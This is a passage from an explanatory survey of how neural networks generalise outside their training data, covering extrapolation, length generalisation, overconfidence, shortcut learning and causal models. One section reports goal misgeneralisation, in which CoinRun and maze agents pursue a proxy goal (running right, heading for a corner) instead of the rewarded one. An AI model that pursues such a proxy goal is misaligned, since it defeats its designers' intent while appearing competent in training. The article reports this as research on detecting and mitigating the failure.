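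Whether a network's output grows linearly or drifts towards a constant depends on how the input differs from the training data. In the $x^2$ example, the input gets larger, and the network extends the last slope it learned. Noise, blur and a change of artistic style make an image unfamiliar without making its pixel values much larger, so the signal inside the network tends to weaken and the output drifts towards a constant. If an applicant's income is ten times higher than any in the bank's records, a ReLU network will probably extend the trend it found among high earners. If a software fault scrambles the whole application, a deep network may instead predict roughly the average default rate. Rocha and colleagues point out that the constant can be more dangerous, because people are less likely to question an ordinary-looking answer than an absurd one.

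Kang and colleagues expect unlimited growth mainly in networks that predict unbounded numbers from a few inputs and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. But they also observed the weakening signals in networks without these layers, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that nobody can yet say exactly when a network's predictions will drift towards the constant.

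### Longer inputs

A model also has to continue past its data when an input is longer than any in training. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies tasks on strings of symbols by the kind of memory they need. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s takes one bit of memory, however long the string is. Reversing a string requires a stack, which gives access only to the most recently stored item. Writing a string twice requires a tape, which gives access to any item.

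In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from different levels of this hierarchy. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They generated new training strings continually, so the models did not fail for lack of short examples. Each model's score was the percentage of output symbols it got right on the test strings, and a score of at least 90% counted as success.

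The study compared several designs. A recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size. An LSTM is a kind of RNN that can also learn to count. Another design adds a stack to an RNN, and another adds a tape. Transformers process all the symbols at once. The table shows each design's best result on six of the 15 tasks, and how many of the 15 it passed.

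| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Reverse a string | 62% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Write a string twice | 50% | 58% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| Add binary numbers | 50% | 56% | 53% | 100% | 54% |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50% | 53% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| Sort symbols | 28% | 99% | 78% | 71% | 92% |
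| Tasks passed, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

Guessing gets 20% on sorting and 50% on the other five tasks. With a few exceptions, the recurrent networks succeeded when they had the kind of memory the task needs. Sorting is one exception, because counting how often each symbol occurs is enough to solve it.

The researchers also examined how some of the successful networks worked. In an RNN trained to tell odd from even, the internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol. To reverse a string, the networks with a stack stored each symbol as they read it, then removed the symbols in reverse order. These procedures work at any length, although small numerical errors can build up over long strings.

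Transformers failed on most of the tasks, including some of the simplest. Transformers keep track of order by attaching numbers to each symbol that represent its position, and Delétang and colleagues suspect that this method causes the failures. In a string of 150 symbols, many of those numbers are unlike any in training. The signals in the transformer's first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for 150. The researchers tried five ways of representing positions, and none solved the problem.

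An average over such a wide range of lengths can hide partial success. A model that was perfect on inputs of up to 60 symbols and performed at chance on longer inputs would score only 52%. Chang and Bisk therefore recommend measuring how gradually performance declines as problems get harder. Delétang and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, but they could not rule out that a different training method would find parameters that work.

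### Learning long chains from short ones

The transformers in those main experiments had to produce the whole answer without using any of their own output as input. Language models that write a reasoning trace can use their earlier steps as input. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this can make.

In one task, the input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point on one of them, and the model must name the last point of that chain. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably solve this in a single step for every chain length. But a transformer with one layer can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy if it writes out the points along the chain.

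Ran-Milo and colleagues then asked whether a transformer would learn to do this through reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. An inefficient method can still earn full reward, since a model that mostly steps backwards and only occasionally forwards will eventually reach the right end. They prove that training nonetheless leads to the direct route if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The trained model also succeeds from starting points further from the end than any in training. If these easy examples become too rare, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer, and even an exponentially long training run barely changes the model.

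A likely reason is that an untrained model starting one step from the end will sometimes take that step by chance, and the reward then reinforces moving forwards. A model starting far away will wander between the chains and reach either end about equally often, so the reward gives little information about which steps were good. Once the model has learned to move one link forwards, it can repeat that step from anywhere.

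The proof covers a simplified, single-layer transformer. The chains have the same length in training and testing, so only the number of steps to the end increases. The researchers report that experiments with language models on mathematical problems support their findings. Intermediate steps also helped the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on a cellular automaton.

### The claim that only exact models extrapolate

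The recurrent networks handled longer strings because they had learned the procedure that produces the answers. Rocha and colleagues generalise from such cases, arguing that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. They mean that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism in a way that preserves the mechanism's relations for every admissible input. A computer that multiplies $x$ by itself meets this condition for squaring, apart from rounding errors, but a chain of straight pieces does not, however closely it fits. Their paper is a preprint from September 2026, and they say that their criterion is not a theorem.

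Rocha and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks will fail to extrapolate most mechanisms, and that larger networks will fail in the same way. They note that a network processes a distant input in the same way as a familiar one, so the calculation gives no indication that the input lies outside the data. They also argue that a fitted approximation matches the mechanism only where the training data made it match, whereas a structurally equivalent model matches it everywhere by construction. Finally, a ReLU network can represent only piecewise linear functions exactly, and few mechanisms of interest are piecewise linear.

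However, the premise about approximations shows only that nothing guarantees their answers far from the data. Those answers can still be right, or close enough. The claim is nearly true by definition if success means perfect agreement at any distance, but it needs evidence if success means being accurate enough for some purpose.

A model that can represent the mechanism also needs data that show which of the possible functions is the right one. A ReLU network can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth exactly, but if it was trained on only three of them, nothing in the data would make it produce the other 47. A model can also be exact in one respect and approximate in another. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from a centre, and gave some of them only $r$ as input. These networks were as accurate in new directions as in the training directions (errors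 of 0.046 and 0.049). At new distances, where they relied on a fitted curve, their error was 4.88, about twice that of ordinary networks.

### Networks that learned the right function

Linear functions are the clearest success for fitted networks, and they fit the criterion well. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions as their earlier theorem, a ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin. With $d$ inputs, $2d$ well-chosen examples are enough, so a network with one input needs only one example on each side of zero. When the researchers restricted some inputs to positive values or kept one fixed, the errors outside the data became much larger. They suggest that shortcuts similarly do harm because the data lack certain combinations. If all the camels in a collection of photographs are in deserts, no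 example shows what a camel looks like elsewhere.

Engineers can use this result for non-linear problems by building the non-linear part into the neural network. For example, to find the shortest distance from a starting point to a town, an algorithm can add each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the connecting road, then take the smallest sum. A neural network designed to take the smallest sum has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that neural networks with suitable designs and training data could predict shortest paths on larger road systems than those in the training data. This agrees with Rocha and colleagues' view that current systems are exact only where people have supplied the right structure.

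Modular addition is a harder case for that view. In addition modulo 113, the total returns to 0 when it reaches 113, as the hours do on a clock. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described small networks that first memorised part of a table of this kind and only much later in training learned to fill in the missing entries. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023, after training it on 30% of the table. It represented the numbers as positions on circles, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. To add $a$ and $b$, it gave each possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms like

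$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 112. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct answer.

Nobody built this method into the network, so training can find a computation with the right structure by itself. Training also found the method that the RNNs use to tell odd from even, although their designers supplied the loop that reads one symbol after another.

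Grokking is weaker evidence about extrapolation, however, because the missing entries were a random sample of the same table and the network had seen all 113 numbers in other sums. Although the network's cosines are also only approximate, its answers can be exactly right, since a small error rarely changes which candidate has the highest score. Rocha and colleagues would object that turning an approximate score into a definite answer does not make the computation exact. But anyone can check all 12,769 entries, and if every answer is right, the distinction makes no practical difference for that table.

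### When an approximation is good enough

Many uses don't require an exact answer. The line $8x-16$ underestimates $x^2$ by $(x-4)^2$, so its error grows slowly at first. At $x=4.5$ it predicts 20 instead of 20.25, an error of about 1%. At $x=5$ the error is 4%, and at $x=10$ it is 36%. Whether the network extrapolates well enough depends on how far the new cases are from the data and how much error is acceptable.

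A decision can be correct despite even larger errors. Suppose the bank only needs to know whether $x^2$ is greater than 50. The true value passes 50 at about $x=7.07$, and the line passes it at $x=8.25$. Beyond $x=4$, the line gives the wrong decision only between these two points. It gives the right decision for every larger $x$, even though its error grows without limit.

Scientists also rely on approximations outside the range of the data they were based on. Newton's law of gravitation differs in structure from general relativity, but engineers use it to plan the paths of spacecraft. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues may never have learned the exact rules, but nearly all its moves were legal in puzzles with promoted pieces.

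Small errors become more serious when a system feeds each approximate result into the next step. Suppose each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles any error it receives. The final error can reach about 105. If the steps pass errors on without enlarging them, it is at most 0.002. An approximation can be accurate enough for one prediction, or for a process that does not amplify errors, and still fail in a long calculation that amplifies them.

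Rocha and colleagues say that a fitted network could refute their criterion by exactly matching a mechanism that is not piecewise linear on shifts chosen to expose any mismatch. Most useful extrapolation would fail this test. They also accept a more practical test of whether more data or larger networks keep improving performance outside the training distribution for mechanisms that the networks cannot represent exactly.

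### Confidence far from the data

Inaccurate answers do less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. A classifier usually computes a score $f_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}.$$

With two classes, a difference of 2 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%, a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Far from the data, a ReLU network's scores follow straight lines. If the lines have different slopes, the difference between the scores keeps growing, and so does the network's confidence.

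*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input to a ReLU network, multiplying the input by a large enough number brings the probability of some class as close to 100% as one likes. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that the input has to be further away before the confidence becomes extreme. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

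The theorem is compatible with the drift towards a constant because it concerns inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A network can therefore become less confident when an image is noisy and still be very confident about impossible pixel values a million times larger. Hein and colleagues note that high confidence on unfamiliar inputs can also occur with real images, but their theorem does not establish how often.

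Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because each unit responds to one training example, and its response fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score approaches zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images added to the training data. They also searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, and trained on that. This made the networks much less confident about noise and images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

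### Knowing when to abstain

Drift towards a constant can be useful if the constant leads to a cautious decision. Kang and colleagues trained a network on a ten-class task to predict the points for each option. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 80%. Without using the image, the best constant predictions would be $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ points for any answer and 0 for abstaining, and a network that made them would always abstain. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network's predictions moved towards these values and it abstained more often.

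This network scored far better on unfamiliar images than an ordinary classifier, and fairly close to an ideal version that the researchers had calibrated on those images. But the ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it could not abstain. A fairer baseline would abstain whenever its confidence fell below 80%. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available, and that they wanted to show how the choice of loss affects decisions on unfamiliar inputs.

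Another approach is to use a separate detector to identify out-of-distribution inputs, but an input can be unusual without being difficult for the model. If a clinic sends the hospital only X-rays of adults with pacemakers, a detector could easily tell this group from the usual mix of patients. The model may still do well on these X-rays if its training data contained many such patients. Kang and colleagues note the same limitation in their measure of how unusual a dataset is.

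In a small test from 2026, two common signals of unfamiliarity pointed in the wrong direction. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on 1,200 values of $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, then tested them at distances from 2.2 to 4. In terms of the squared distance, $u=x^2+y^2$, the training data cover 1 to 4.84 and the test queries cover 4.84 to 16. The sine function repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28, so a query at distance 3, where $u$ is 9, has a counterpart with the same answer at $u=2.72$, inside the training range. A query at distance 2.5, where $u$ is 6.25, has no counterpart there, because no number of full periods brings it into that range. Of all the queries, 56.3% had a counterpart in the training range, so anyone who knew the period could answer them from the training data.

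The queries with a counterpart in the training range were on average further from the training data than the others (1.16 compared with 0.82), because one of the bands that repeat that range lies near the outer edge. A detector based on distance would therefore rate these queries as less reliable on average, even though the training data contained enough information to answer them. The researchers also trained six networks and measured how much they disagreed, a common sign of uncertainty. The networks disagreed more on the queries with a counterpart (0.78 compared with 0.57). Their average error was more than 4 on both groups, far larger than their disagreement, although the true values lie between −1 and 1.

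A program that searched for a formula did much better. It recovered $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from the training data, and its errors on the queries with a counterpart were no larger than rounding errors. But the data had no noise, and the researchers had included sine among the building blocks for the search. When they removed it, the program returned a wrong formula, and the only warning was a worse fit to the training data.

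The figure of 56.3% also depends on knowing that the function repeats, which the training data cannot prove because they cover only about 0.6 of a period. If we trust the formula that the program found, we can also use it to calculate the other 43.7% of the answers. Otherwise, we need another reason to believe that the function has this period, such as knowledge of the process that produced the data.

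## Why models learn correlations that do not last

The networks that fitted $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ made errors where they had no training data. A model can also make errors on inputs that look ordinary, because it relies on a shortcut that worked only in training. Standard training does nothing to avoid shortcuts, and it favours any shortcut that lowers the training loss more than the feature the engineers intended the model to use.

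### Colour against shape

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a test called Coloured MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a model that recognised every digit would still match the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one training set and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test set.

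| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Both together | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model that minimises the training error follows colour, even if it can use both features. In the combined training data, colour is right and shape wrong for 21% of the digits, while the reverse is true for only 11%, so the most accurate rule follows colour whenever the two disagree. Holding out some of the training digits would not reveal the problem, because colour would be right for 85% of those as well.

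A small network trained in the ordinary way classified 87.4% of the training digits correctly, but only 17.1% of the test digits. It probably exceeded 85% in training by memorising some of the reversed labels, and probably exceeded 10% on the test by making some use of shape. A network given the same digits in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test.

High confidence does not mean the model is right here either. When colour and shape point to the same answer, that answer is right 94% of the time in training but only 25% of the time in the test set. A well-fitted model should therefore be very confident in these answers, even though they are mostly wrong in the test set.

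More digits from the same two training sets would not help. Adding a third set of the same size as each of the others, in which colour matched the label only 10% of the time, would reduce the overall accuracy of predicting from colour to 60%, and minimising the training error would then favour shape.

### Features that are easier to learn

The model relies on colour in this example because colour predicts the training labels better. A model can also rely on a feature because it is easier to learn, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Testing for this requires two features that predict the labels equally well.

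Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, set up such a test by training a small LSTM to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every training review of one sentiment contained the word "film", and no training review of the other did, so the network could classify all of them correctly by sentiment or by that word alone. When tested on reviews of the second sentiment that did contain "film", it got 19.7% right, which means it went by the word about four times in five. In similar tests on photographs of faces, networks learned whether a person was male more readily than whether the person had high cheekbones.

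Once a model relies on an easy feature, training tends to do less to teach it others. With log loss, each example changes the model's score in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the right label. At the start of training, when that probability is 50%, the gap is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the probability to 99%, the gap is 0.01, and the example contributes 50 times less to learning any other feature. The network may then never learn a harder feature, even if that feature would work in more settings. Researchers call this gradient starvation. It is weaker when the easy feature is an imperfect predictor, as in Coloured MNIST, because the examples it gets wrong still produce a large gap.

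### Generalising by rule or by similarity

Which feature a model tends to learn is separate from how it uses the features it has learned. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. It will answer "dax" whether it follows the rule that green things are daxes or copies the label of the most similar example. If the training examples also include a purple circle labelled "fep", the rule still gives "dax", and the new example confirms that shape doesn't matter. But similarity no longer gives a clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with the new fep.

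Dasgupta and colleagues compared these two situations in real data. When they trained the LSTM only on reviews without the word "film", it correctly classified 84% of test reviews that contained it. When the training data also included "film" reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy on those test reviews fell to 30%, even though the network could have fitted the extra reviews without changing how it classified sentiment.

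The same thing happened with faces. A network trained to recognise men correctly classified about 60% of blond men when its training images included blond women but no blond men. When the researchers removed the blond women and kept the total number of images the same, its accuracy on blond men rose to about 75%. More varied data can therefore reduce accuracy if it includes some combinations of features but not others.

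The result depends on more than the strength of the correlation. A different mix of faces with the same correlation between the two features (0.58) did almost no harm, but it included some examples of the combination used in the test, which filled the gap in the training data.

In simple two-dimensional problems, linear models generalised by rule, models built explicitly on similarity did not, and neural networks fell in between. Neither approach is always better, but similarity can be safer for data with many rare exceptions. For example, someone who has learned from gulls and sparrows that birds fly will be wrong about penguins, but comparing a new penguin with known penguins gives the right answer.

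### Equal scores, different behaviour

If several rules fit the training data equally well, chance can decide which one a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently outside that distribution.

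They trained 50 image classifiers with a standard design, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other chance choices. They also trained 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, all starting from one model already trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

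| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images did not predict which would do better on pixelated ones. But the random seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the models' scores by roughly 56 points on average, while the seed typically moved the result by two or three points either way.

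D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like Coloured MNIST, where the shortcut gives the best training score. Picking the best of several runs can help only when their results differ, and ten training runs on Coloured MNIST gave almost the same poor result, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the test set.

They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the models gave probabilities that matched the true frequencies about equally well on the four camera types used in training, but clearly not equally well on a fifth. Accuracy across all ten models also varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, although only 287 images came from that camera. A clinic using it could get a worse model by chance, and the standard test would not reveal this.

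### Hospitals and camera traps

Medical images contain many accidental clues to the diagnosis. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that neural networks could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and that pneumonia detectors often did worse at hospitals outside the training data. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, one where 30% of the patients have pneumonia and one where 2% do. A model that identifies only the hospital and gives every X-ray from the first one a higher score has an AUC of 0.76 on the combined data. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

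D'Amour and colleagues describe another case from 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis. The marks would be missing if a clinic used the network to help decide which lesions were suspicious in the first place.

Large and varied training sets do not always prevent such failures. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a network trained on more than 3 million images that automatic wildlife cameras took in 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but on other datasets from the same region its accuracy fell, in the worst case to 36%. This result does not show what went wrong, because sites can differ in background, camera distance and angle, and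 the other species present.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most current measures of how well models transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained uses. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the article reviews a few examples and reports no new experiment. Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracy on ordinary data correlates with their accuracy on shifted data, which also counts against the claim.

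The article's practical advice is still sound. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that users test a model on their own labelled images before relying on it, for example with online tools that let people try a model without installing it. With only 200 local images, a wildlife researcher could measure an accuracy of 36% to within about 7 points, easily enough to distinguish it from 97%.

### An agent that ran past the coin

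In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to pursue a shortcut instead of the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

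Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct in every training level, but the agent earned the same reward whether it learned to reach the coin or to go right. The researchers suggest that going right was easier to learn.

A further test showed that two parts of the system had learned different shortcuts. The critic, which predicts future reward, predicted the highest reward next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor, which chooses the moves, kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases.

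Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

A few training levels that break a correlation are not always enough to stop a model from relying on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes agents trained on three maze tasks. In one, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the agents went for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in the third task.

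Rare exceptions may have little effect on what an agent learns because they barely change its average reward. If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, so it may produce one that close to it instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore selected training levels by regret, the difference between the highest reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret only where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often in training.

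In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. But the highest possible reward is hard to estimate. In the task with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own past scores. With exact values from a program that solved each level, the same method worked in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals.

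*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied which parts of a goal carry over to new situations. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one target and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a score fitted to some of the pairs, the scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs.

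The agents' preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents also gave the new feature much less weight than they otherwise would have, an effect that resembles gradient starvation. For example, an agent that has learned to find black crosses can find red crosses by their shape, so training does little to teach it about red.

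Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. But in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An engineer therefore has to test each system rather than assume that agents will always prefer shape.

### The cost of giving up a shortcut

A model that ignores a shortcut is less accurate for as long as the correlation lasts. In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule scores 85% on the training distribution and the shape rule scores 75%. If a fraction $q$ of future digits resemble the test set and the rest resemble the training data, the colour rule scores $85-75q$ per cent and the shape rule still scores 75%, so the colour rule is more accurate when $q$ is below about 13%.

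Many features that people call spurious also carry real information. Pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, and a model that uses this difference will be more accurate as long as it stays at those hospitals and the rates don't change. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the ink around a skin lesion may reflect things the doctor knew that are not visible in the image. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. By that definition, calling a correlation spurious involves a forecast, which the training data alone may not justify. Data from several sources can hint at which correlations will last. The match between colour and label fell from 90% to 80% between the two training sets, while the match between shape and label stayed the same. Invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues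 propose, looks for features whose relationship to the label is stable in this way.

Avoiding a shortcut can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, so an engineer who chose the one that did best on pixelated images would lose almost no accuracy on ordinary ones.

Engineers who know what the shortcut is can try to balance the data. In Coloured MNIST, they can give more weight to the 15% of training digits whose colour does not match the label. If those digits count for half of the total, the colour rule scores 50% and the shape rule still scores 75%, so training favours shape. The fit is noisier, though, because the effective sample size falls by about half. Giving one training set more weight than the other does not help, because colour matches the label at least 80% of the time in both.

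Balancing has had mixed success. Someone has to identify the shortcut and label it in every example, and a large network can memorise the heavily weighted examples instead of learning a better rule. How engineers balance the data also matters. Dasgupta and colleagues found that adding examples of a missing combination did more to make networks follow a rule than removing examples of the competing combination, even when both reduced the correlation equally.

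Selecting levels by regret also reweights the training data, and it does not require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance. But like balancing, it needs some training cases in which the shortcut fails. The original CoinRun levels included no such cases, so no choice of weights could have taught the agent to go for the coin. The researchers had to create new levels, which they could do because they already knew the coin was the goal.

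## What causal models add

A causal model makes explicit the kind of knowledge the researchers used to redesign the CoinRun levels. It specifies which variables affect which others, so people can use it to calculate what would happen if one part of the world changed. Many researchers hope such models will keep working where models fitted to correlations fail.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days, that it rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, and that a barometer's needle always matches the pressure.

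Someone who sees the needle low should expect rain with a probability of 80%. This is a prediction from seeing the needle, and a model fitted to past records of needle readings and rain can make it. The bank's model makes the same kind of prediction when it predicts default from an application.

If someone pushes the needle low with a finger, its position no longer carries any information about the pressure. The chance of rain is then the same as on any other day,

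$$P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{needle low})) = 0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.1 = 31\%,$$

where $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of observing. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records alone cannot answer this, because customers will react to the new price.

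Imagining concerns what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the pressure was low yesterday and it rained, would it have rained if the pressure had been high? Nobody can rerun yesterday, and even perfect experiments on other days would not answer the question. Suppose each day has a hidden number between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and it rains on low-pressure days when the number is below 80. If it rains on high-pressure days when the number is below 10, then one in eight of the rainy low-pressure days would also have been rainy at high pressure. If it instead rains on high-pressure days when the number is above 90, none of them would have been. Both versions give rain on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, so no record of pressure and rain, and no experiment on pressure, can distinguish them.

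Questions about what would have happened under a different treatment matter in medicine. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which some patients died without receiving a drug, and about 2% of them would have survived with it. No trial could measure this figure, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug. The researchers could calculate it only because they had specified the mechanisms themselves.

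### Why more records do not settle causal questions

The 31% answer assumes that the needle does not affect the weather. The records of needle readings and rain fit equally well with the absurd theory that a low needle causes rain, and under that theory pushing the needle low would cause rain 80% of the time.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that this situation is normal for structural causal models, in which a function sets each variable from its direct causes and some unobserved factors. If someone picks such a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, then with probability 1 the data at one level leave some questions at higher levels unanswered. In particular, observational data do not determine the effects of all interventions without added assumptions, however much data or computing power is available.

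Critics of the no-free-lunch theorem objected that real problems are not random draws. The same objection to the word "random" applies here only to the step from doing to imagining, where exceptions exist. For instance, if experiments show that the needle matches the pressure every time, we also know where it would have pointed yesterday at a different pressure. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model, another produces the same observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

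They also warn against reading the theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible. If we assume that pressure affects both the needle and the rain, and that nothing else connects them, ordinary records of all three are enough to calculate the 31%. The assumption has to come from a source other than these records, such as an experiment or knowledge of how barometers work.

A system that acts can run some experiments itself, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of doing. But an agent can only experiment on what its actions change. The CoinRun agent acted constantly during training, but none of its actions could move the coin away from the end of the level.

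### When only one mechanism changes

A causal model can also reduce the data needed for learning, because one part of it can change while the rest stays the same. For example, a model that treats each pair of results from two dice as a separate outcome needs a table of 36 probabilities, of which 35 are free because they must all add up to 1. If the model includes the fact that the dice do not affect each other, it needs only two tables of six, with 10 free numbers in total.

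If someone swaps one of two dice for a loaded one, a learner with a single table for both dice has to relearn all 35 free numbers. A learner with a separate table for each die keeps the table for the unchanged die and relearns only five numbers. For large samples, estimating a table adds code length per roll roughly in proportion to the table's free numbers divided by the number of rolls. The learner with the single table therefore needs about seven times as many new rolls to become equally accurate. With ten dice, the single table has about 60 million free numbers, but a learner with separate tables still relearns only five when one die is swapped.

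The saving depends on the assumption that the dice are independent. If hidden magnets made them land on matching faces, the learner with two tables could never represent the pattern, while a learner with the full table would pick it up given enough rolls.

Causal models apply the same idea to variables that do affect each other. The barometer model splits into three mechanisms:

$$P(\text{pressure})\;P(\text{needle}\mid\text{pressure})\;P(\text{rain}\mid\text{pressure}).$$

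Pushing the needle replaces the middle factor and leaves the other two alone. A wetter climate might change only the first. We could also factor the same probabilities in the wrong causal direction, starting with the needle and then giving the pressure for each needle position. This fits the records just as well, but more factors may need relearning when something breaks. If the barometer starts to read wrong 10% of the time, only the middle factor changes in the causal version. In the other version, two factors need relearning, because the share of days with a low needle rises from 30% to 34% and the chance of low pressure when the needle is low falls from 100% to 79%.

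*Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) describes the hope that only a few mechanisms change at once in many real distribution shifts, so that a model with the right causal structure could adapt by updating a few parts.

### The argument for predicting from causes

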